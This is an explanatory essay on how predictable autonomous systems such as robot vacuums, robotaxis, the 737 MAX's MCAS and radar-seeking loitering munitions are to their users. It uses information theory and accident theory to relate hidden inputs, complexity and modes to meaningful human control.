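# How predictable autonomous systems are to their users, and what this means for meaningful human control

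## What it means for a user to predict an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, carries out a task without further input from its user, the person who starts, directs or supervises it. Robot vacuum cleaners and some missiles are examples. Such a machine is predictable to its user to the extent that the user can say in advance, with the knowledge they have, what it will do or bring about. Much of the literature concerns weapons, where a wrong prediction can kill someone, but the main difficulties also arise with robot vacuum cleaners.

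The owner of a robot vacuum that cleans her flat every weekday at ten can predict that the floor will be clean by eleven, and that the machine will get stuck on the fringe of the hall rug about once a week. She can't predict the path it will take. The engineer who wrote its software has never seen the flat. He can predict that the machine will back off and turn when its bumper touches something, and that it will head for its charger when the battery runs low, but not where, because he doesn't know where the chairs are. A visitor who has never encountered a robot vacuum and sees it come out from under the table can predict almost nothing, perhaps not even whether it will stop before it hits her foot.

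How predictable an autonomous system is depends on the system, who is predicting, and what they are trying to predict. A machine's owner can predict when it will start better than its engineer can, but the engineer is probably better at predicting what it will do at a wall. Two people can therefore disagree about how predictable a machine is without either being wrong about the machine.

According to *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a machine's predictability depends on its environment, how it interacts with that environment and how complex its task is, as well as on its technical design. That list omits people, but Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) hold that how far operators can anticipate a system depends partly on their capacity to understand it. In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, written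 for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), they also hold that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable.

Predictability can also be defined without reference to what a particular user knows. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a research field of that name, liability for damage depends on whether any available and conceivable diligent method could have foreseen the harm. The prediction may even come from a second AI system that forecasts where the first will succeed. A harm can therefore be predictable in this sense and still completely surprise the person at the controls. Courts may well want this standard, but a user has to act on what she knows or feels she knows, and the two can differ.

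### Autonomous from whom

Autonomy is also relational. Müller (2012), in *Autonomous Cognitive Systems in Real-World Environments*, proposed that X is autonomous from Y if X pursues its goals without input from Y. Müller added that this independence comes in degrees and can hold for one kind of input but not another. For example, the vacuum cleaner steers without its owner but starts when she has told it to. Müller also requires Y to be an agent, so an animal that can live only in one particular cave is no less autonomous for depending on it. By the same reasoning, a machine that takes all its input from the room around it and none from its user counts as fully autonomous from her.

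Müller uses "input" to mean what another agent supplies. Engineers use the word more broadly, for anything a machine's behaviour depends on, such as commands, sensor readings, stored data, settings and messages from other machines. In this broader sense, an autonomous system relies on inputs throughout its operation. Its hidden inputs, the ones its user does not know about, are a large part of why it can surprise her.

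Autonomy and surprise also go together because people want autonomous systems most in situations they can least foresee. Müller points out that autonomy helps only in surroundings that nobody has fully anticipated. If a maker can list every situation in advance, a table that pairs each one with a response is enough. Müller accepts that autonomy means less control and less predictable behaviour, but argues that easier interaction outweighs these drawbacks, since humans are already practised at dealing with other agents by reading their goals.

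Because the definition leaves Y open, the same machine can be classified in two ways at once. *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy* (Lodwich, 2016), an opinion essay, gives the example of a highly automated weapon that its operator regards as automatic and the opponent, who cannot control it, regards as autonomous. This example concerns control, and knowledge of what the weapon will do may be divided differently. A loitering weapon, for instance, is an unmanned aircraft that circles over an area until its sensors find a target and then dives into it. If it is designed to attack radars, the operator knows which type of signal will trigger it but, as the ICRC notes, not which radar it will attack, or where or when. The crew of a radar station know whether they are transmitting, which the operator does not, but they do not know which type of signal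 will trigger the weapon.

Some definitions of autonomy include unpredictability, or something that entails it. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft from November 2026, Lundgren and Wood object that this prejudges the debate. Their main example is learning during use. A weapon that can alter its own program during use almost certainly cannot undergo the testing required before an armed force could lawfully deploy it, so including such learning in the meaning of "autonomous" makes autonomous weapons unlawful by definition. Their general objection holds, but they go too far in criticising their main target, a 2022 definition by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard. That definition allows a weapon to change its own rules but does not require it to.

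Under Lundgren and Wood's base definition, a machine-based system is autonomous if, when functioning properly, it can identify and pursue processes after activation without human input at the time, in service of a goal that a human set. This definition leaves open whether anyone can predict the result. The ICRC concludes that all autonomous systems are unpredictable to a degree, because their environment triggers them at a time and place that the user does not know.

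### Determinism, reliability and understandability

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) gives perhaps the plainest definition of predictability: the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do. The definition covers both correct and incorrect outcomes, and its wording helps distinguish predictability from several ideas that people often use in its place.

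A deterministic system can still be unpredictable to its user. It always does the same thing in the same circumstances, but a user who does not know the circumstances cannot tell what it will do. Müller observes that even a purely scripted system, which looks up the state of its environment in a finite list and performs the action listed for it, can surprise its makers once enough factors combine. A system can also be predictable without being deterministic. If a vacuum cleaner picks a random direction after every bump, its owner can still be fairly sure that after an hour in an open room it will have covered most of the floor.

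Reliability is how consistently a system performs its task as intended. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022), a glossary based on the concerns of an international panel of experts, separates reliability from predictability because a failure can itself be predictable. For example, a vacuum cleaner that jams on the same rug every week is unreliable, but its owner can predict the problem and roll up the rug first.

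*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives a neater example, with six imaginary AI systems that drive cars. All six have the same average score, 62.5 per cent, over journeys that vary in how winding the road is and how thick the fog is. For one system, a simple curve relating success to windingness predicts the results quite well. For another, a simple curve relating success to fog does so. For the last two, it would take a more complicated function to capture any pattern, if there is one at all.

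Suppose every journey either succeeds or fails, and one car fails on exactly the most winding 37.5 per cent of journeys. A passenger who knows this and has seen the map can predict the outcome of every journey correctly. A second car fails just as often, but its failures are unrelated to anything she can observe. The best she can do is predict success every time, which will be correct for 62.5 per cent of journeys. The cars are equally reliable, but she can work out which journeys to refuse only with the first.

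Understandability, how far a person can grasp why a system behaves as it does, is different from predictability, and a system can have either without the other. The owner of the vacuum cleaner can predict that it will return to its charger without knowing how it finds the way. The engineer understands the steering routine completely but cannot say which chair leg will stop the machine. Predictability also concerns what people can know beforehand. When a delivery robot fails to bring its parcel, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* treats the key question as whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, which an explanation afterwards does not answer.

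Article 36, an advocacy organisation that works on weapons policy, ties understanding more closely to predictability. In a podcast on autonomous weapons, it argues that users need a sufficient understanding of a system because without it they lose predictability. The vacuum cleaner example suggests that this depends on whether conditions change. Long familiarity can substitute for understanding as long as conditions stay the same. Once the owner moves house, her list of trouble spots is worthless, and knowing how the bumper works becomes useful.

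### Acts and effects

Predictability can also be divided by what the user is trying to predict. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study of military AI, draws these distinctions, and *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) sets out the terms. Predictability in general is the "extent to which a system's outputs or effects can be anticipated". Technical predictability concerns whether the system performs its task as accurately as it did in testing or earlier use. Operational predictability is the degree to which someone can anticipate the system's individual actions, and it varies with the setting, any adversary and the operator's grasp of the system. The general definition covers effects as well as outputs, so the user may also try to predict the outcome. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner may pick up as much dust at home as it did in the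 laboratory, and its owner may be fairly sure that the floor will be clean by eleven without knowing where the machine will be at twenty past ten.

The ICRC instead distinguishes between narrow and broad predictability. Narrow predictability is knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, and broad predictability is knowing the outcome that will result. The narrow sense differs from Holland Michel's technical predictability, though the two are easy to confuse. Image-recognition software can be technically predictable, performing the same in the field as in testing, even when nobody can follow the process inside it.

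The ICRC illustrates the broad sense with the anti-personnel landmine. A mine can be highly reliable, and it works by a very simple process, exploding when anything over a certain weight presses on it. But nobody knows who will step on it, or when. The ICRC attributes the mine's indiscriminate effects on civilians to this lack of knowledge. Those effects led states to prohibit such mines in 1997.

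The user of a mine knows what it will do but not what effect it will have. With some other machines, the user can predict the effect but not exactly what the machine will do. *Autonomy Reconsidered*, by Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, uses two toasters to explain the common contrast between automation and autonomy. One runs for a fixed time whatever the bread, and the other senses how brown the toast is. The user of the first knows exactly when the toast will pop up but not whether it will be burnt, while the user of the second knows how brown the toast will be but not when it will pop up. Sensing moves the uncertainty from the effect to the machine's action, which is an improvement when making toast.

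A strong chess program is the extreme case. A weaker player cannot reliably predict its moves, however closely she pays attention, because if she could, she could play those moves herself and would be as strong as the program. Yet she can predict with near certainty that she will lose. The program's strength explains both facts. She predicts the result from the program's goal and its skill at reaching it, much as Müller expects people to deal with autonomous systems, and she does not need to predict the individual moves.

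Goodrich and colleagues offer a more exact way to express this, though they devised it to measure how much a robot needs to rely on others. A robot's behaviour potential, BP, is the set of all paths its algorithm can produce within a time limit, from any starting state. Its success potential, SP, is the subset of those paths that lead through a goal state. They call the ratio |SP| / |BP| "fulfilment". When it equals 1, every path reaches the goal, so a user can predict that the robot will reach the goal without knowing which path it will take. Their example is a thermostat that has a powerful enough air conditioner and twenty minutes to cool a room to a set temperature. Someone who does not know how warm the room is cannot predict how long the air conditioner will run, but can predict that the room will be cool enough at the end.

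A forecast based only on a system's goal can be badly wrong. In one simulation, a robot has to cross a 17-by-17 grid to the far corner. It gains 2 points for arriving, loses 1 whenever it moves into a wall, and moves in the chosen direction only 40 per cent of the time. From the cells around one spot near the start, the best policy is to head back to that spot, because the narrow passages beyond it make a collision too likely for the reward to be worth pursuing. An onlooker who knew only the robot's goal would have predicted that it would head for the far corner.

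Chess also makes prediction look easier because "the program will win" is a single yes-or-no fact, and what happens to the pawns doesn't matter in itself. The Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense* discusses the Hunter 2-S, a system of drones that, according to its maker Halcon, coordinate with each other in a swarm. How the swarm will use each drone is likely to be unpredictable, and the article argues that this can make the swarm more reliable in achieving its overall objective, because it becomes harder to defend against. That may well be right, but a commander can't infer from this the swarm's other effects, such as which streets the drones will cross or what else they will hit on the way.

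### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough control over grave decisions to remain responsible for them. The term is used mainly in the debate on autonomous weapon systems, which are weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The parties to that debate disagree about what the requirement demands. Prediction matters because users exercise much of their control over an attack before activating the weapon, when they decide whether, where and for how long to activate it. They can make those decisions well only if they can predict what the weapon will do.

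Theories differ on how much foresight control requires. The ICRC links the requirement to the law of armed conflict, since a commander who cannot foresee the consequences of activating a weapon will find it difficult to meet the legal duties that govern attacks. A supervisor who can switch the system off also needs foresight, because judging when to step in requires knowing how the system is about to behave. While the commander's duties depend largely on the system's effects, the supervisor has to anticipate its acts in time to stop them. A person who can predict the result but not the system's next act might therefore decide responsibly whether to launch it and still not know when to switch it off.

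## How unknown inputs make a device hard to anticipate

A child steering a toy car by remote control sees a wall and turns the car just in time. A robot vacuum cleaner turns at the same wall because its bumper has touched it. Information about the wall reaches the toy car's wheels through the child, so she knows that the car will turn before it does. In the vacuum cleaner, the information goes straight from the bumper to the motors, so the owner, who may be in another room, may not know that it is about to turn.

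### Behaviour as a function of inputs

A formula makes this more exact. What a device does, b, is a function of three things:

b = f(u, e, s)

Here u is the user's command, e stands for the readings the device takes from its surroundings, and s is its internal state, which includes its settings, its battery charge and anything it has stored. The function f is fixed, so the same command, readings and state always produce the same behaviour, b. If a maker redesigns the device to run without commands once someone has started it, the redesign removes u, the one input that the user was certain to know. The behaviour still depends on e and s, usually more than before, because the readings now have to determine what the commands used to determine.

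The internal state is easy to forget because people can't see it. If the vacuum cleaner mapped the flat while the bedroom door was shut, it may skip the bedroom today even though the door is open. The internal state also includes modes, anything the device has learned, and most of the "random" numbers its software uses, since programs generally compute these from a starting number called the seed. Anyone who knew the seed and the program could work out every random turn in advance, but the owner doesn't know the seed, so the turns are effectively random to her.

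A user may not know that an input exists, what its present value is, or how it affects what the device does. For example, pressing a button in the kitchen might run a garden sprinkler only if the soil is dry and the water tank, which the neighbours also use, is at least half full. The owner thinks the button is the only input. Her husband knows the whole rule but can't see the soil or the tank from the kitchen, so he doesn't know their present state. A house-sitter can read the soil moisture and tank gauges but doesn't know what they have to do with the sprinkler.

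The husband needs the gauges moved to the kitchen. The house-sitter needs an explanation of how the sprinkler works, or time to work it out. If he notes both readings and the result each time he presses the button, and the four combinations of dry or wet soil and full or empty tank are equally common, he will have seen all four after eight or nine presses on average. From then on he can predict the sprinkler every time. The owner could record the results of a thousand presses and learn only that the sprinkler runs about one time in four, and she would probably suspect a loose wire.

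She is also the most likely of the three to be confident and wrong, because her husband and the house-sitter at least know that they are missing some information. If the soil stays dry and the tank stays full for her whole first month, the sprinkler will do what she tells it to every time, and she will have no reason to think it could do anything else.

### Measuring the uncertainty

Suppose each of the two conditions holds half the time, independently of the other. Someone who knows this, and knows she has pressed the button, should give the sprinkler a 25 per cent chance of running, because ½ × ½ = ¼.

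Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, has a measure of how unsure she is. This measure, entropy, comes in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, which is the most that a yes-or-no question can have, and zero bits means that she already knows the answer. If the chance of a "yes" is p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For p = ¼, this comes to 0.50 + 0.31 = 0.81 bits. She is a little less uncertain than she would be about a fair coin toss, because she has reason to lean towards "no". If she checks the soil, her uncertainty changes as follows.

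| What she knows | Chance that the sprinkler runs | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Only that she has pressed the button | 25% | 0.81 bits |
| The soil is wet | 0% | 0 bits |
| The soil is dry | 50% | 1 bit |
| The state of both soil and tank | 0% or 100% | 0 bits |

The soil is as likely to be wet as dry, so checking it leaves her with half a bit of uncertainty on average. But if she finds that it is dry, she is less sure of what the device will do than she was before she checked, because she has lost one of her reasons for expecting nothing to happen. A particular answer can raise a person's uncertainty in this way, but Shannon proved that learning a fact never raises it on average.

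However, checking the soil doesn't make her guesses more accurate on average. From the kitchen, she would guess "no" and be right 75 per cent of the time. After checking, she is certain to be right when the soil is wet and has an even chance when it is dry, which again averages 75 per cent. But she now knows which of her guesses she can rely on, and that may be very useful if she can put off pressing the button.

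Knowing one input to a device can be useless without knowing another. Many staircases have a light with a switch at each end, and flipping either switch turns the light on or off. Someone who knows how one switch is set, but not the other, can't tell whether the light is on. If each switch is equally likely to be in either setting, she has one bit of uncertainty about the light both before and after she checks her own switch.

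More hidden conditions do not always make a device's user more uncertain. If the sprinkler needed ten hidden conditions instead of two, it would run once in 1,024 presses. A user who always predicted that nothing would happen would be wrong only when it ran, and the entropy would be about 0.01 bits.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became so steep that the wing might stall, or lose lift. Airliners seldom fly at such angles, so MCAS did nothing on a normal flight, and pilots could predict how the aircraft would behave without knowing the software existed. Most pilots had not heard of it because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. MCAS took the angle from a single sensor, a small vane on the side of the fuselage.

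In October 2018, mechanics fitted a faulty angle-of-attack sensor to a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air. According to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), the crew of the next flight had trouble with the aircraft's pitch, the angle of its nose. They kept control by switching off the motor that MCAS used to tilt the tailplane, and they landed at Jakarta. But their entry in the defect log was incomplete, and nobody repaired the fault.

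The next morning, 29 October, another crew took off in the same aircraft. The faulty sensor showed an angle that was far too steep, and MCAS pushed the nose down. Each time the pilots brought it up, MCAS pushed it down again. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board (AP, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, 2019).

MCAS had received a reading of a steep angle and had responded as its designers intended. In terms of the formula, the function f was intact and one reading in e was false. The pilots knew their own commands and could see and feel the nose dropping, but they did not know that any software connected the vane to the tailplane. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the KNKT's finding that the fault led to interactions between aircraft and crew that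 the crew "did not understand or know how to resolve".

The hidden input was one of several causes. The KNKT listed nine contributing factors, and Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) explains that a factor counted if removing it would have made the accident less likely or less severe. The factors included reliance on one sensor, and the investigators also faulted training and maintenance. The previous evening's crew did not know about MCAS either, but they survived because switching off the motor works whatever is driving it. A user who cannot explain a machine's behaviour can sometimes still stop it, if she has a switch that works regardless of the cause and thinks to use it in time.

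Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds. Both Lion Air crews took about eight, according to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*. Boeing had also assumed that a pilot could counter MCAS just by pulling back on the control column. In a simulator test in December 2018, investigators and Boeing found that the column became too heavy to move after only two activations that the pilot did not counter.

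The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in the investigation, examined those assumptions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The pilots had faced several alarms at once, and Boeing had never evaluated how the combination might affect their ability to recognise which procedure to follow. The NTSB found that US guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about how pilots would respond but gave no clear direction on multiple alerts. The crew had plenty of information but lacked the one fact they needed to judge which parts of it to believe.

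Boeing told airlines about MCAS in November 2018, after the Lion Air crash. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading again set off MCAS, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. By then pilots could know that the input existed, but they still had to recognise, within seconds of take-off and among the alarms, that its value was wrong.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

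On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Many of the driverless taxis that Waymo runs there stopped at intersections with their hazard lights flashing. Passengers and other drivers could see that the traffic lights were out, but they could not tell how a Waymo would respond, even by watching other Waymos, because some stopped and others drove on.

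Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn, but occasionally a car first asks a human in a remote office for confirmation. That Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests in a short time that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Whether a car moved therefore depended on whether it had sent a request and how quickly someone answered. The speed of the answer depended on how many other cars, in streets the passenger could not see, had also sent requests.

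According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the remote staff respond when a car sends a question but do not watch the cars continuously, and the car's software can use or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is enough when questions are rare and arrive independently, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

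Such an arrangement can fail abruptly, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 20 staff are free to help San Francisco and that each request takes half a minute, so they can answer 40 a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, hardly any car waits more than a few seconds. If 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes 200 cars are waiting, the next car will wait five minutes, and the delay is still rising. Doubling the requests has turned a pause that passengers would barely notice into a wait long enough to block a street. This would explain why, as Waymo says, the confirmation checks had worked well in smaller outages. Waymo was unprepared for the larger outage even though it knew every rule in its own software.

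The number of robotaxis that stalled is a little uncertain. The city's transportation authority, summarising a hearing on 2 March, puts it at over 1,500 (SFCTA, 2026). But *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car can stop several times, and Waymo had only slightly more than 2,500 vehicles in all its cities, so the authority's figure is probably a count of stoppages. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

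The power cut also disabled mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and this may have kept some cars from reaching the remote office for an answer. Waymo blamed the backlog and did not mention lost connections. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a car could also be stuck because of a request that a different car had sent. The backlog also delayed emergency dispatchers trying to clear the streets, who made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and in one case waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

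Many ordinary people also did not know that this input existed. *The Remote Back Seat Operators (RAOs) report*, from the Office of Senator Markey, describes the industry's reliance on remote workers as largely unknown to the public before his investigation in 2026. Waymo had published an outline of its remote assistance in 2024, but passengers do not generally read such documents before they ride.

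Waymo responded by sending the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. This should make them easier to predict in the next power cut, but it also adds an input, because a car's behaviour at a dark signal may now depend on whether Waymo has noticed the outage and alerted the fleet. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should now demand some proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could put out the traffic lights, cut the phone network and block roads within the same minute, a combination that people would not see in ordinary driving.

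### Weapons that wait for a radar

The only thing the user of a radar-seeking loitering munition doesn't know about the crucial input is its value. She knows that the input exists and exactly what it does.

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is the usual example. Its main sensor is a radio receiver, which can detect a radar and find its direction from the radio pulses the radar sends out. While it circles, the Harpy compares the signals it picks up with stored descriptions of enemy radars, and when a signal matches, it dives at the source. IAI calls the weapon "fire and forget" (IAI, 2025) and advertises that a crew can launch it without prior intelligence on where the target is. It can stay over an area for up to nine hours and attack without human supervision, according to CEPA, a think tank that works on European security.

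The weapon is useful because its user doesn't know where the radars are. If she did, she could send an ordinary missile. Radar crews keep their transmitters off much of the time to avoid being found.

According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), users of autonomous weapons are unlikely to know which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. The ICRC explains that after the user activates the weapon, the vehicle or victim triggers the strike when sensor readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the radar signature or shape of a type of military vehicle.

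The entropy measure shows how uneven the user's knowledge is. Suppose there are ten radars of the right type in the area, exactly one will transmit during the weapon's nine hours, and every radar and hour is equally likely. The user has no uncertainty about what type of target the weapon will hit, but 6.5 bits of uncertainty about which radar it will hit and in which hour, because there are ninety equally likely combinations. That is eight times as much uncertainty as the person with the sprinkler had in the kitchen.

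Those figures are based on the assumption that the radars switch on at random. In a war, the enemy controls this input and has good reason to conceal or falsify it. A cheap transmitter that imitates a radar can draw the weapon away. The ICRC thinks autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than comparable systems are in peacetime, partly because of such deception, hacking and unforeseen interactions with other weapons.

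Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on weapons and the conduct of hostilities, raised the further difficulty that a loitering munition might dive at a radar on infrastructure that civilians also use. He was speaking to the news agency AFP, in an interview published in French as Boursorama's *Robots tueurs* (2026) during negotiations in Geneva that November. The Harpy's receiver detects the radar's signal, which would be the same on an airport roof as in an empty field. The presence of civilians is therefore not an input to the weapon and does not affect what it does, though it greatly affects the consequences.

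The formula needs a second line to cover such cases. If r is the result and w is everything in the world that bears on it, then

r = g(b, w)

A user who knew every input to the machine could work out b, its behaviour, and still be wrong about r, because some of w may never pass through a sensor. The owner of the robot vacuum cleaner has the same problem on a smaller scale if she has left a necklace on the floor. The machine doesn't register the necklace and will follow its usual rule for floors, so she needs to know the necklace is there to predict r.

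### When knowing the inputs is not enough

Hidden inputs are not the only reason a machine can be hard to predict. A user who knew all the inputs to a deterministic machine, and the rule that connects them to its behaviour, could in principle always predict it, but she may not be able to work out the answer soon enough.

A chess program has almost no hidden inputs. The position is on the board, and anyone can read the code of Stockfish, one of the strongest programs. But to find the program's next move with pencil and paper, a person would have to repeat its calculation. If the program examines a million positions before it moves, which takes a modern computer about a second, a person working through one position a minute without sleeping would need just under two years. Müller's point that even a scripted system can surprise its makers once enough factors combine therefore applies even to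 people who can read the whole script and know every input and what it does.

She could partly get around this limit by running a second copy of the program, which would give her an answer in a second. The prediction would then come from a machine, and she would have to make sure that the copy received the same inputs, which may include some she hadn't considered. For example, a chess program playing against the clock searches deeper on a faster processor, so its move can depend on the computer and on what else the computer is doing. A copy also helps only if there is time to run it before the original acts, so a perfect simulation that took a minute would have been of little use to the pilots of the 737 MAX.

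Knowing an input roughly may also not be enough to predict what a device will do. If a vacuum cleaner sets off one degree to the left of the direction its owner expects, it will be seven centimetres off course after four metres, enough to miss a chair leg it would otherwise have hit. Her forecast of its path is useless from then on, even though she knew the position of every chair and had the direction nearly right.

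Even with more knowledge or a faster computer, a user cannot work out the value of an input that does not exist yet. When a crew launches a Harpy, the radar it will strike may be switched off, and the radar's operators may not have decided when to use it. Even a user who knew every present fact would therefore have only probabilities for what the weapon will do in six hours.

Some future inputs are easy to forecast. A street lamp with a light sensor turns on at dusk, and anyone can look up the time of sunset. Inputs are hardest to forecast when they depend on what other people will do, because the user has to predict those people to predict the machine. Waymo's passengers would have needed to forecast how many other cars would send requests in the next ten minutes, which depended on who had ordered taxis and where they were going.

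Facts that the machine does not sense can change after launch too. Gisel gave the example of a fighter who surrenders or is wounded after someone activates an autonomous weapon but before it fires. The law of armed conflict then forbids attacking him, but the weapon may be unable to take the change into account. The user could correctly predict that the weapon would fire at a person who matched its target profile, and still be wrong about whether that person could lawfully be attacked.

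The key factor in all these cases is the time between the user's last chance to intervene and the machine's action. A supervisor with a live video link and a stop button can keep learning input values as they arrive and, if she has time, act on them. Someone who has launched a fire-and-forget weapon can do neither, which is one reason armed forces limit the area and time in which such weapons operate.

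Before launch, the user can still know that the weapon will attack any radar of a given type that transmits in the area, even though she cannot know whether one will. That conditional prediction may be enough if she would accept the result whatever the input turns out to be. Gisel described the missile defences on warships in roughly these terms. Soldiers supervise them but do not approve each shot, and they cannot know beforehand which missile will come or when. He considers the risk to civilians limited on the high seas, against incoming missiles with a recognisable signature. The crew would want the system to shoot down any of those missiles. The user of a Harpy can accept every possible result only if she has reason to think that no radar in the area stands on a building that civilians use, and that this will still be true nine hours later.

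## Other causes: complexity, hidden modes, learning and interaction

A machine can surprise even a user who knows every outside input to it. In the formula b = f(u, e, s), those inputs are her commands, u, and the machine's readings, e. To predict the machine's behaviour, b, she would also need to know its internal state, s, and the rule, f, that turns all three into behaviour. For many modern machines, nobody knows all of f, not even the people who built them.

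### More combinations than anyone can test

Suppose a machine's behaviour depends on 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the door is open, the battery is low or the clock has passed midnight. Two conditions can combine in four ways, three can combine in eight, and each further condition doubles the number. Thirty conditions give 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, combinations. An engineer who tested one every second without stopping would need 34 years to test them all. With ten more conditions, she would need almost 35,000 years.

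With eight well-chosen tests, testers can put every pair of the 30 conditions through all four of its combinations, so they can quickly find faults that depend on only one or two conditions. Faults that need many conditions at once are harder to find. If each condition holds half the time, a random test has a 1 in 32 chance of triggering a fault that needs five particular conditions, but only about a one in a million chance if the fault needs twenty. A maker could run 100,000 tests, never trigger the twenty-condition fault, and honestly report that the machine works.

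Testers also have to think of a condition before they can test for it. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes how eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

Ordinary programming errors add to the problem. In his report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at those rates 2,000 to 10,000 errors would remain. Scharre nevertheless thinks it a mistake to call complex systems simply "unpredictable", because their users may predict them well under most conditions, even if they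 can't say with confidence where those conditions end.

### Normal accidents and layered safeguards

The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents on this difficulty in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody has listed. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part passes straight to the next, leaving people little time to step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however hard its operators try to prevent one, and he called such accidents "normal" for this reason.

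The textbook case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. In Scharre's account, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their pipework closed, and a repair tag for another system covered the light that would have shown this. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with about 2,000 alarms, needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one.

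Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons. If they are complex and tightly coupled, they are bound to fail given enough use, and designers may be unable to calculate how often. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each encounter has a 63 per cent chance of happening at least once in a million encounters. Weapons of one type also share their software, so a thousand of them could all make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas soldiers tend to make different ones.

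UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) compares Perrow's theory with an opposing one, high reliability theory, as the political scientist Scott Sagan had done. Proponents of high reliability theory point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which manage dangerous technology with few accidents. They credit good organisation, constant training and redundancy (safeguards that duplicate one another). If three independent safeguards each fail once in 100 times, all three will fail together only once in a million.

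That figure is correct only if the failures are independent. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off the power supply, and the tsunami it set off disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators. Multiplying the separate failure rates of the supply and the generators would have greatly underestimated the chance of both failing together. UNIDIR adds that extra safeguards create new interactions and can encourage operators to take more risks.

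The two theories conflict less than they appear to. Any machine with a fixed chance of failing will fail eventually, so knowing that accidents are inevitable doesn't help much in deciding whether to use it. High reliability theory concerns how often accidents happen, and good organisations can make them rarer. But Perrow's theory also implies that nobody can calculate that rate from a system's design, because the calculation would leave out the interactions that matter most. Airlines can instead measure the rate by counting accidents over millions of flights, but an army has no such record for a weapon it has never used in a war.

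Scharre favours layered safeguards. He praises C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. Its software blocks fire around friendly aircraft, and a soldier also has to confirm each target. The software tracks aircraft more precisely than a person could, but the soldier may notice something the software has no rule for. The two are likely to fail for different reasons, so their failures are closer to independent than those of two copies of the same software.

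### Modes and automation surprise

A mode is an internal setting that changes how a system responds to the same input. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) explains modes to pilots with the example of a universal remote control. Someone presses the power button to start the DVD player, but the television goes off because the remote is in TV mode. Some people solve the problem by going back to separate remotes. According to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that treats the same input differently in different modes.

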